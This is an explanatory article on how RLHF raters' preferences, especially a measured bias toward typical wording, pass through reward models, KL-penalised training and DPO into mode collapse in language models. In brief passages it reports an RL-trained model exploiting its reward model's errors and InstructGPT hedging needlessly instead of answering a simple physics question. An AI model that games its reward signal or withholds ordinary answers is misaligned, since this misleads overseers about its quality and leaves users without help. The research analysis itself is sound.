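# How human raters in RLHF push language models toward or away from unusual outputs

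## How do people's ratings become a language model's habits?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers show raters (people they pay to compare or score answers) two or more answers to the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and adjust the model to write more answers like the ones raters chose. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) dates the standard form of RLHF to 2017 and lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the systems trained with it. Because the raters' choices are the training signal, their tastes in wording can become the model's habits, including tastes nobody set out to teach.

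*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019). Raters in that project liked summaries that copied sentences from the source text, and the trained model copied heavily. The researchers thought its summaries were fairly poor, although the raters had scored them highly.

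Raters' preferences for or against unusual language could reach the language model in the same way. Tracing this requires distinguishing what raters prefer, what a second model learns from their choices, and what the language model does after training, because evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the next.

### From a base model to a preference pair

RLHF starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It continues whatever a user types, which often doesn't give the user a useful answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, includes an example in which GPT-3 receives a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog and responds with three more story assignments.

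The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Ouyang and colleagues had raters write these answers for about 13,000 prompts. SFT is optional. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of an early assistant, Bai and colleagues replaced it with a lighter step that they liken to prompting.

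Raters then compare answers. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Bai and colleagues had raters chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the reply the rater picked. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, and a program then split each ranking into pairs (nine ranked answers make 36). All three methods produce preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one.

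Ziegler and colleagues first asked raters to score answers, but two good raters would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted as raters got used to the changing model. Asking raters to choose between answers avoids these problems but loses information. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties. Bai and colleagues let raters say how strongly they preferred an answer, but discarded the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally, so finding one answer somewhat smoother counted as much as finding it far better.

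### The reward model

Training involves far more answers than people could read, so developers build a stand-in for the rater. This reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If A's score is higher by 0.405, its chance is 1/(1 + 0.667), or 60 per cent, so A wins three times for every two wins of B. The gap is the natural logarithm of those odds, log(1.5). Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set the average score of the human-written examples to 0.

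Training uses the formula in reverse, working from the raters' choices to the scores. The reward model's scores are poor at first. For each preference pair, the training procedure computes a loss, $-\log P(\text{chosen over rejected})$, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. If raters prefer answers with some feature to otherwise equal answers without it 60 per cent of the time, the loss is lowest when the feature adds 0.405 points to an answer's score.

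Pooling the ratings hides how much raters disagree with each other. A 60:40 split may mean that every rater leans slightly towards A, or that six in ten always want A and the rest always want B. The reward model ends up with the same gap of 0.405 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a minority with a firm preference from a group of raters who are all nearly indifferent.

The reward model is also an imperfect stand-in for the raters. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices of raters they had trained on and 69.6 per cent of the choices of new raters. The small drop suggests that the scores capture tastes the raters share. But the models still mispredict about three choices in ten, so they could score some features higher or lower than people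 would.

### Optimisation under a KL penalty

The language model now writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO, in all three of these projects) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process would drift towards any text that happens to score well, sensible or otherwise. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

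$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Stiennon and colleagues include the penalty because it discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

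The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β allows more drift. Stiennon and colleagues report three runs with the same starting model and reward model. The final divergence was 3.8 at β = 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07, and 19.0 at 0.05, so halving β gave five times the drift. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. At that setting, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start is penalized by 0.02 × log(10), or about 0.05 points, which is much less than a gap of 0.405.

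The formula has an exact best solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the ideal trained model, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Since β divides the score, a small β can turn a modest gap in score into a large gap in frequency.

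Real training only approximates this optimum, and it can exploit the reward model's errors. To test for this, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and checked it with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. The researchers also found that reward-model scores overestimated how well successive versions of their assistant would do with raters. A large part of this gap arose because the test prompts differed from the raters' conversations.

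### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal by a shorter route. Its starting point is the formula for the best solution, solved for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts a rejected answer's score from a chosen answer's. The remaining score gap goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. It equals β times the difference between the chosen answer's log-ratio and the rejected answer's, where each log-ratio measures how much more probable that answer has become since the start of training. Training widens this difference over the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

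*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the technique, reports results as good as or better than those of PPO-based methods, with hardly any tuning. It leaves open how DPO compares with an explicit reward model on prompts unlike those in the training data. DPO also makes raters' tastes harder to study, because there is no separate reward model for researchers to test.

### Who the raters are and what they are told

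The raters in the early papers were small teams of freelancers. Stiennon and colleagues recruited them through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers did not keep raters who were too slow or who agreed with them too rarely.

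Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale. They first tested how well candidates spotted sensitive content, how closely their rankings matched the researchers', and how well they answered delicate prompts. The pass mark for agreement was roughly 75 per cent.

By contrast, Bai and colleagues began with US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, took the 20 or so who produced most of the data, and kept people based on how sophisticated and varied their writing was in the conversations. They did not filter raters by agreement, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for not doing so.

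Casper and colleagues point out that choosing raters because they agree with researchers introduces a selection effect into the data. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) describes agreement with other raters and with experts as the two standard criteria for screening. Such screening probably also removes people with eccentric tastes in prose, though none of these papers tests this.

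The instructions given to raters favor certain qualities. Stiennon and colleagues told raters to consider a summary's essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on the earlier items. "Style" meant matching the style of the original post. A separate rubric for coherence asked for text free of English errors but gave priority to being understandable. Ouyang and colleagues count "writing in clear language" as helpful and suggest that raters decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Neither list includes originality. In a side evaluation on potentially toxic text, Ouyang and colleagues' raters scored each continuation by how unsurprising it would be to find it on the internet, but those scores were used to evaluate models, not to train them. Bai and colleagues mostly left "helpful" to the raters' intuition,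 adding that lying isn't helpful.

The instructions given to raters can also affect how the finished model behaves. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned the raters' preference for hedged answers. They did not test this explanation.

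Raters who chose between two answers by flipping a coin would agree 50 per cent of the time, so that is the baseline for the agreement figures in the table. The table also includes figures from *Safe RLHF* (2023), which compared separate judgements of helpfulness and safety with a single overall preference.

| Study | Who agrees with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with each other, training data | 72% |
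| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with researchers, summaries from one model | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other, summaries from the same model | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who produced training data, with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters used only for testing, with each other | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Raters with researchers | about 63% |
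| *Safe RLHF* | Raters with each other, helpfulness alone | 69.00% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters with each other, safety alone | 66.53% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters with each other, one overall preference | 61.65% |

Secondary accounts misreport some of these numbers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) gives the agreement among raters as 76 per cent at OpenAI and 63 per cent at Anthropic. OpenAI's own figures are 72.6 and 77.3 per cent, and it screened raters for agreement with its researchers, not with each other. Anthropic's 63 per cent is the agreement between its raters and its researchers, which it measured only after the fact.

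Two raters disagree about a quarter of the time or more, and they disagree more often on hard cases. Stiennon and colleagues found that even researchers agreed only about 65 per cent of the time when comparing two summaries from the same trained model, or about 95 per cent if they had discussed the comparisons. Most preference pairs get one rater and no discussion. In close calls, a mild dislike of a word could plausibly decide which output the rater prefers.

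Developers now also get ratings from users and AI judges, as well as from contractors. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that the answers feed later reward models. AI judges are language models that rate answers in place of people. *Safe RLHF* used both GPT-4 and human raters to compare its models. Some ratings credited to people may also come from AI, since Casper and colleagues warn that people in this kind of work increasingly use chatbots to do their tasks. The agreement rates from 2020 to 2022 do not show how much of the rating in 2026 is done by contractors, users and AI judges.

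### Four meanings of "unusual"

The claim that raters punish unusual language can mean four different things, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

A base model gives each successive word in a text a probability, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the text's log-likelihood. A word with a probability of one in ten adds −2.3 to the sum, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand adds −6.9. The lower the log-likelihood, the more surprising the text is under the model. Typicality bias is a tendency to choose whichever of two equally good answers is more probable in this sense.

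Language can also be non-standard, like a dialect that differs from the standard written form. A dialect is ordinary to the people who speak it, and a base model may assign it a fairly high probability after a prompt in the same dialect. Who the raters are and how they speak matters most here.

Originality is a judgement that readers make. A shuffled dictionary page is highly improbable, but nobody would call it original, and a fresh comparison may use only common words. Measuring originality therefore requires asking people, who may disagree.

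Finally, language can be overused, meaning that it appears far more often in a model's text than in human text. An overused phrase may be probable, standard and unoriginal, but its frequency across thousands of answers is odd.

Raters can't easily catch this last kind because they normally see one pair of answers at a time, or at most a handful of answers to one prompt, and never the model's output as a whole. Suppose a phrase appears in 1 per cent of the answers that people write and in 20 per cent of a model's. A rater who sees it in a sentence where it fits has no reason to object. If both answers contain the phrase, it adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out of the Bradley–Terry gap. Someone who rates answers full-time may notice the repetition after a few weeks, but the job is still to pick the better of the answers on the screen.

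## Do raters mark down unusual wording?

Raters have a modest tendency to choose answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, at least when language models wrote both answers. It's unclear how much of this comes from a dislike of unusual wording, because mistakes and muddled reasoning can also make text improbable. Almost all of the evidence concerns log-likelihood, so we can infer little from it about how raters treat dialect or original writing.

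### The HelpSteer test

The most direct test is by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, lists *Verbalized Sampling* for 2026. The researchers assume that the score raters give an answer depends partly on how well it does the task and partly on how typical its text is:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

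Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's quality, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its log-likelihood under a base model, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. A positive typicality weight, α, means that raters have a typicality bias.

Estimating α requires pairs of equally good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues took theirs from *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset for which about 200 raters in the United States scored answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They used the correctness score to measure quality and treated the helpfulness score as the raters' overall verdict. This gave them 6,874 pairs in which two answers to the same prompt had the same correctness score.

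For each answer, they computed the average log-likelihood per token (a word or part of a word) under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to the helpfulness verdicts, replacing the gap in reward with α times the gap in average log-likelihood.

The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. These estimates are about eight and nine standard errors from zero, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

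If the tokens of answer A are on average 2.7 times as probable as those of answer B (a gap of 1 in average log-likelihood), then with α at 0.57, A would win 64 per cent of the time. Most pairs in the data have a smaller gap. The published odds ratios imply that the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.6, which corresponds to tokens that are 1.8 times as probable. With a gap of that size, the odds in favor of the more typical answer are between 1.42 and 1.47, so it wins about 59 per cent of the time.

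Raters choose an answer 59 per cent of the time when it is one standard deviation more typical than its rival, and 41 per cent of the time when it is one standard deviation less typical. Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe this difference as a rise of 17 to 19 percentage points in the chance of winning. Compared with an even contest, the more typical answer gains about 9 points.

The researchers repeated the analysis on all 28,283 pairs of answers to the same prompt, adjusting for differences in correctness instead of requiring a tie. The weights were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49, but the odds per standard deviation were higher, at 1.80 and 1.83. Both can be true because likelihood varies about twice as much in the larger set of pairs. The spread may be wider because wrong answers are often improbable too, in which case likelihood partly measures quality.

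These regression weights apply to the average log-likelihood per token, while the equation for the raters' score uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total, so putting 0.57 straight into the equation would overstate the raters' preference a hundredfold.

### Four more datasets

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also ran a simpler check on four other datasets. They sampled 2,500 preference pairs from each and counted how often a base model gave the chosen answer a higher likelihood than the rejected one. If typicality were unrelated to the choices, this would happen in around 50 per cent of pairs.

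The datasets differ in who judged the outputs. OpenAI's TL;DR data, from Stiennon and colleagues, contains human raters' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. People also scored the answers in *HelpSteer2* (2024). GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe the Skywork data as a hybrid.

| Base model | TL;DR (people) | HelpSteer2 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Skywork (hybrid) |
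|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.4% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6% | 60.8% | 59.0% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2% | 56.2% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.3% | 58.4% | 60.2% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.4% | 59.8% | 59.5% | 59.6% |

The paper's text reports an effect of 4 to 12 points above chance, but two of the twenty figures are lower, at 2.4 and 1.6 points, both for the TL;DR summaries. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points in either direction, so the lowest figure is compatible with no preference.

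The paper also reports that the effect is generally stronger in larger base models. This is true of the summaries, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama model has the highest figure, but on HelpSteer2 and Skywork the highest figure comes from Qwen3-4B, one of the two smallest models.

I give the TL;DR result the most weight because it comes from people choosing between texts, as in standard RLHF. Even when the probabilities come from the base model that shows the largest effect, the raters picked the less probable summary in about 44% of pairs.

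The HelpSteer2 figures look stronger, but this check doesn't adjust for quality at all. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so raters nearly always found the more helpful answer more correct too. If correct answers tend to be more probable, that alone could push the figure above 50 per cent.

UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, whose preferences may not match people's. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared AI judges with the users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' replies. They sorted pairs of replies by the difference in perplexity, which is lower the better a model can predict the text, and checked how often people and AI judges picked each reply. Four of the six judges in the main comparison favored predictable replies more strongly than people did, as did all the Llama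 2 and Llama 3 models in a follow-up. The researchers left GPT-4 out of this test because they couldn't obtain perplexities from it.

AI judges also differ in whether they favor predictable writing. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had seven small models choose the better of two very short stories. The four OLMo-2 models slightly favored the more predictable story, and the three Zephyr models slightly favored the less predictable one. Only one of the seven preferences was clearly different from zero. Ratings from an AI judge therefore can't stand in for human ratings on this question.

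### Other reasons a probable answer might win

All of these results are correlations, because none of these studies made an answer's wording less typical and measured how its rating changed. The HelpSteer test comes closest to a fair comparison because it matches answers on correctness, but it matches them on nothing else.

Matching pairs on correctness leaves out coherence, which has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness in the original HelpSteer data. An answer that wanders or contradicts itself may get the same correctness score as a clear one, yet be both less helpful and less probable. *HelpSteer* includes a coherence score for every answer, so researchers could also match pairs on coherence and see how much of the typicality weight remains. *Verbalized Sampling* doesn't report such a test.

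Plain errors would have a similar effect. Suppose a base model gives the expected word a probability of one half and a misspelling of it one in 10,000. The misspelling lowers the answer's log-likelihood by about 8.5, or by 0.085 per token in a 100-token answer. Seven such misspellings would account for one standard deviation of the gap in the HelpSteer test. A rater who marks the answer down for them is penalizing errors rather than unusual style.

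Length is harder to assess. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that short texts can look unpredictable just because they are short. The first few tokens are hard to predict without context, and a short text has few later tokens to bring the average down. One of their models produced a one-word story, "Silence", with an average surprise (negative log-likelihood) of 6.2 per token, compared with about 2 for their ordinary stories. They solved the problem by giving the scoring model the prompt first, and the formula in *Verbalized Sampling* also takes the prompt into account. But a long answer still gives a base model more context for its later tokens, and raters in the original HelpSteer project slightly favored verbose answers (verbosity had a 0.26 correlation with helpfulness).

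The check on four datasets could have the opposite problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues don't specify whether they averaged its likelihoods per token. If they used totals, short answers would tend to get higher likelihoods, since every extra token lowers the total. Any preference raters had for longer answers would then hide some of the typicality bias instead of inflating it.

Copying from the prompt could also look like a preference for typical text. A base model usually assigns high probability to a sentence that repeats one earlier in its context. Prompts in the original HelpSteer data average about 2,500 characters and answers about 500, so many answers have plenty of text to draw on. Raters who value faithfulness to the prompt might prefer answers that reuse its phrases, and this would appear in the regression as a preference for typical text, even if the phrases themselves were quite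 strange. I don't know how much this matters in practice, but refitting the regression without tokens that repeat the prompt would be a simple way to find out.

Finally, language models wrote the answers, and an improbable sentence from a model is often just the result of a poor word choice. Raters in these datasets saw many sentences like that and probably very few of the improbable sentences that may be a skilled writer's best. We therefore can't learn much from their choices about how they would react to good unusual prose.

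### Text that is too probable

Raters don't simply prefer more probable text, since the most probable text doesn't get the highest ratings. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 texts by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a five-level scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The texts continued the opening words of web pages and were chosen to cover a wide range of likelihoods.

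Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap. In one of their examples, which follows an opening about changes to a company's phone menu, a continuation with a log-likelihood of −229 breaks down into made-up names and fragments of email addresses. A continuation at −86 is an ordinary complaint about the company, and one at −23 mostly repeats the opening.

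This result is weaker evidence against typicality bias than it first appears. Ratings fell only for the most probable texts, which make up less than 0.5 per cent of what GPT-2 produces. These texts were often repetitive, which is a defect in its own right. Across the rest of the range, people on average preferred more probable text, as typicality bias would predict. The finding doesn't show that raters like moderately surprising phrases.

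Two other experiments in the same paper are harder to reconcile with the idea that people respond to likelihood itself. In one, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues paired texts with equal log-likelihoods, one drawn directly from the model and the other drawn at a lower temperature, which makes a model favor its more probable words. Raters clearly preferred the low-temperature text, so something other than total likelihood must have influenced them.

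The researchers also built a method that favored high-likelihood texts but discarded those beyond the turning point. It consistently scored worse than the other methods they compared, which suggests that likelihood is not a good substitute for people's judgements.

To explain the rise and fall, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that people expect text to contain a certain amount of information, measured by its negative log-likelihood. Text with far more than usual is hard to follow, and text with far less is boring.

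A biased coin shows why the most probable text isn't the most typical in this sense. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, with a probability of about 0.6 per cent. Any particular sequence of six heads and four tails has a probability of about 0.12 per cent, but there are 210 such sequences, so together they come up about a quarter of the time. Someone who knows the coin's bias wouldn't be surprised by six heads but would find ten suspicious. Likewise, a paragraph would be odd if every word in it were the most predictable one.

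To test the idea, Meister and colleagues had people rate the fluency and naturalness of stories written by humans and by a version of GPT-2. Stories whose information was within one standard deviation of the model's average got higher ratings than the rest. The human-written story came first in 47 per cent of comparisons and tied for first in another 16 per cent. The worst-rated machine stories were mostly too predictable. Ratings still rose and then fell with information when the researchers divided each story's information by its length, so the pattern isn't just an effect of some stories being longer.

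However, fewer than 5 per cent of the texts were less predictable than the middle range, so the study is good evidence that people dislike very predictable text but offers little evidence about how they judge unusual text. GPT-2 also wrote much worse than current models do, and its texts could be dull in ways that raters of a modern assistant rarely see.

The small preference for the more probable answer in HelpSteer is compatible with a strong dislike of the most probable text possible if most of the pairs that raters see fall where ratings still rise with probability. Modern assistants seldom repeat the prompt over and over, and their less probable answers may more often contain mistakes.

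### Familiarity and novelty

Zhang, Yu and colleagues expected typicality bias because of older work in psychology, including Robert Zajonc's 1968 work on the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. Zajonc found this tendency in experiments using things such as made-up words and unfamiliar characters.

Rolf Reber and colleagues argued in 2004 that people find things more pleasing when they can process them easily. Meister and colleagues cite psycholinguistic research which found that less predictable words take more effort to read, and that reading time depends on the logarithm of a word's probability. If so, a drop in probability from one in ten to one in a hundred slows a reader by about as much as a drop from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. A base model's log-likelihood is therefore a reasonable, if rough, measure of how hard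 the wording is to process.

The psychological findings don't establish that raters choose the answer that is easier to read. Raters have instructions and compare two texts for usefulness, which is quite different from saying how much they like an unfamiliar character. A rater might find an answer slower to read and still choose it because it contains the right information. *Verbalized Sampling* uses the findings to motivate its hypothesis but doesn't measure reading effort or familiarity in the people who rated HelpSteer.

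Another psychologist, Daniel Berlyne, who studied curiosity and aesthetics, argued that people prefer moderate novelty, with pleasure rising as something becomes less familiar and falling once it becomes too strange. Meister and colleagues found a similar pattern for stories. Applied to raters, this suggests that whether they prefer familiar or unusual wording depends on the answers they are comparing. They would pick a clear answer in familiar wording over a confusing one, but might pick a slightly fresher answer over a formulaic one.

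If so, typicality bias might weaken or even reverse as models make fewer errors and raters tire of the models' standard phrases. The mere exposure effect predicts nearly the opposite, since raters should come to like phrases more when they see them every day. Comparing the choices of new and experienced raters on the same pairs of responses would help decide between these predictions.

In a 2012 paper, *The Bias Against Creativity*, Jennifer Mueller, Shimul Melwani and Jack Goncalo argued that people who say they want creative ideas may still reject them, particularly when they feel uncertain, because a new idea is less clearly practical than a familiar one. Raters are often uncertain, especially when judging an answer on a subject they don't know well, so a similar bias among them seems plausible.

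But this work concerns ideas, and both unusual and commonplace ideas can be written in either plain or peculiar language. If raters rejected unusual ideas but were indifferent to wording, the model would learn to make conventional suggestions, and its vocabulary might hardly change. A base model's log-likelihood reflects both how unusual the idea is and how unusual the wording is, because an unexpected idea usually requires some unexpected words.

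### Changing the wording while keeping quality the same

A cleaner experiment, which none of the studies discussed here ran, would rewrite an answer in less expected words while keeping its facts, tone, length and grammar the same. Independent readers would check that both versions meant the same thing and had no mistakes. Raters would then choose between them without knowing the study's purpose. If they chose the original more than half the time, the wording would be the likely reason.

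Nik Khah and Bahreini tried something similar with stories. They wanted pairs written by the same model for the same prompt, similar in length and quality but different in predictability. They generated the stories with a version of Zephyr that has about seven billion parameters, and measured predictability with a separate base model. They tried three ways to produce the less predictable stories.

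The researchers first asked the model for a response that it would give with a probability below 10 per cent, but the resulting stories were, if anything, slightly more predictable than the ordinary ones. They suspect that the model responded with melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may be what a base model would predict for a short story.

Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs, but it also made some of them worse. The two researchers read four of these pairs without knowing which story was generated at which temperature, and scored each story from 1 to 5 for coherence, completeness and relevance to the prompt. All four stories generated at 1.0 got a 5, while those generated at 1.3 got 2, 3, 4 and 4. In the lowest-scoring story, a map shows a river that hasn't existed for centuries, and a character then asks how the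 river can be missing from the map.

The last method generated stories normally and paired those that happened to differ in predictability. For each of four prompts, the researchers read the pair that differed most. Two of the four less predictable stories contained serious breaks in logic and scored 1 and 2. The other two scored 4 and 4.5, and the researchers judged the one that scored 4.5 both better and more creative than its more predictable partner.

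Nik Khah and Bahreini, who were the only two readers, preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or below, compared with one of the more predictable stories, so some of these preferences were probably for stories that made sense. Still, the median scores were close, at 4 for the less predictable stories and 3.75 for the more predictable ones. The researchers don't estimate anyone's taste from these results, and eight pairs and two readers would be too few to do so.

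Their attempt does show why a filter can't easily fix the problem. In the three broken stories, the base model's surprise wasn't concentrated in the sentences where the logic failed, so researchers can't just delete the most surprising sentences and assume that the remaining differences are stylistic. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest using a stronger writer, or human-written stories that people have rated for quality. Even then, two stories with equal quality scores would usually differ in plot as well as wording, so isolating the effect of wording would still require rewriting the same story.

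## How can a slight preference produce nearly identical outputs?

RLHF can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty because reward is highest when the model always gives the answer that raters slightly prefer. Only the KL penalty counteracts this, and a small β makes that penalty weak. The result can be mode collapse, in which a trained model gives nearly the same answer every time, even when many others would be acceptable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and told the same one each time.

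"Verbalized Sampling: How to Mitigate Mode Collapse and Unlock LLM Diversity" argues that raters' typicality bias is a pervasive cause of mode collapse. The mathematics supports the claim that this bias pushes models toward typical outputs, but the bias measured in the paper is too weak to make a model settle on a single long answer.

### How β multiplies a preference

The appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* derives the ideal trained model in a few steps. For a given prompt, training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes the average reward minus the penalty:

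$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimize. Since $r(y)/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, it can move inside the other logarithm:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator may not add up to 1, so dividing it by its sum over all answers, $Z$, gives a probability distribution, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. The expression then equals the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z$. $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best $\pi$ is $\pi^*$.

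*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as an update of beliefs, in which the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

$Z$ cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

In an invented example, raters prefer A to B 60 to 40, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. The gap in score is 0.405. At β = 1, the odds of A are 1.5 to 1, so the ideal trained model gives A 60 per cent of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.1, training is equivalent to a Bayesian update that counts the same evidence ten times, so the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98 per cent of the time.

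Even a 51:49 split among raters becomes 60:40 at β = 0.1 and 88:12 at β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider a score gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. The ideal model would give the higher-scoring answer more than $10^{43}$ times as often as the other. A real training run moves toward this ideal model but may stop long before reaching it.

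Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If A is better and the 40 per cent who chose B made mistakes, a model that gives A 98 per cent of the time corrects their errors, much as a majority vote would. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes this point in defense of some overweighting of majority preferences. But if the raters have different tastes, the 40 per cent who prefer B will rarely get it.

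### Typicality as a tiebreaker

To see what typicality bias would do, Zhang, Yu and colleagues put their formula for the raters' score, including the typicality term $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, into the ideal solution. The noise term cancels. Because $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$ is the same as $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, the base probability now appears twice, and the two powers add up:

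$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If α is zero, γ is 1 and the base model's probabilities are used unchanged. Any positive α raises γ above 1, which increases the ratio between any two unequal probabilities. With γ at 2, for example, odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, and odds of 10 to 1 become 100 to 1. Lowering a model's temperature has a similar effect.

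The bias matters most when many answers are equally good. The quality term is then the same for all of them and cancels, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma}$ alone determines how often each one appears. For this reason, Zhang, Yu and colleagues call typicality bias a tiebreaker and expect it to do the most damage in tasks such as writing jokes and stories.

Suppose a base model produces five equally funny jokes, with made-up probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. If α is 0.57, the lower of the two published estimates, and β is 0.1, then γ is 6.7. The ideal trained model produces the most probable joke about 96 per cent of the time. The least probable joke drops from once in every 12 or 13 requests to about once in 50,000.

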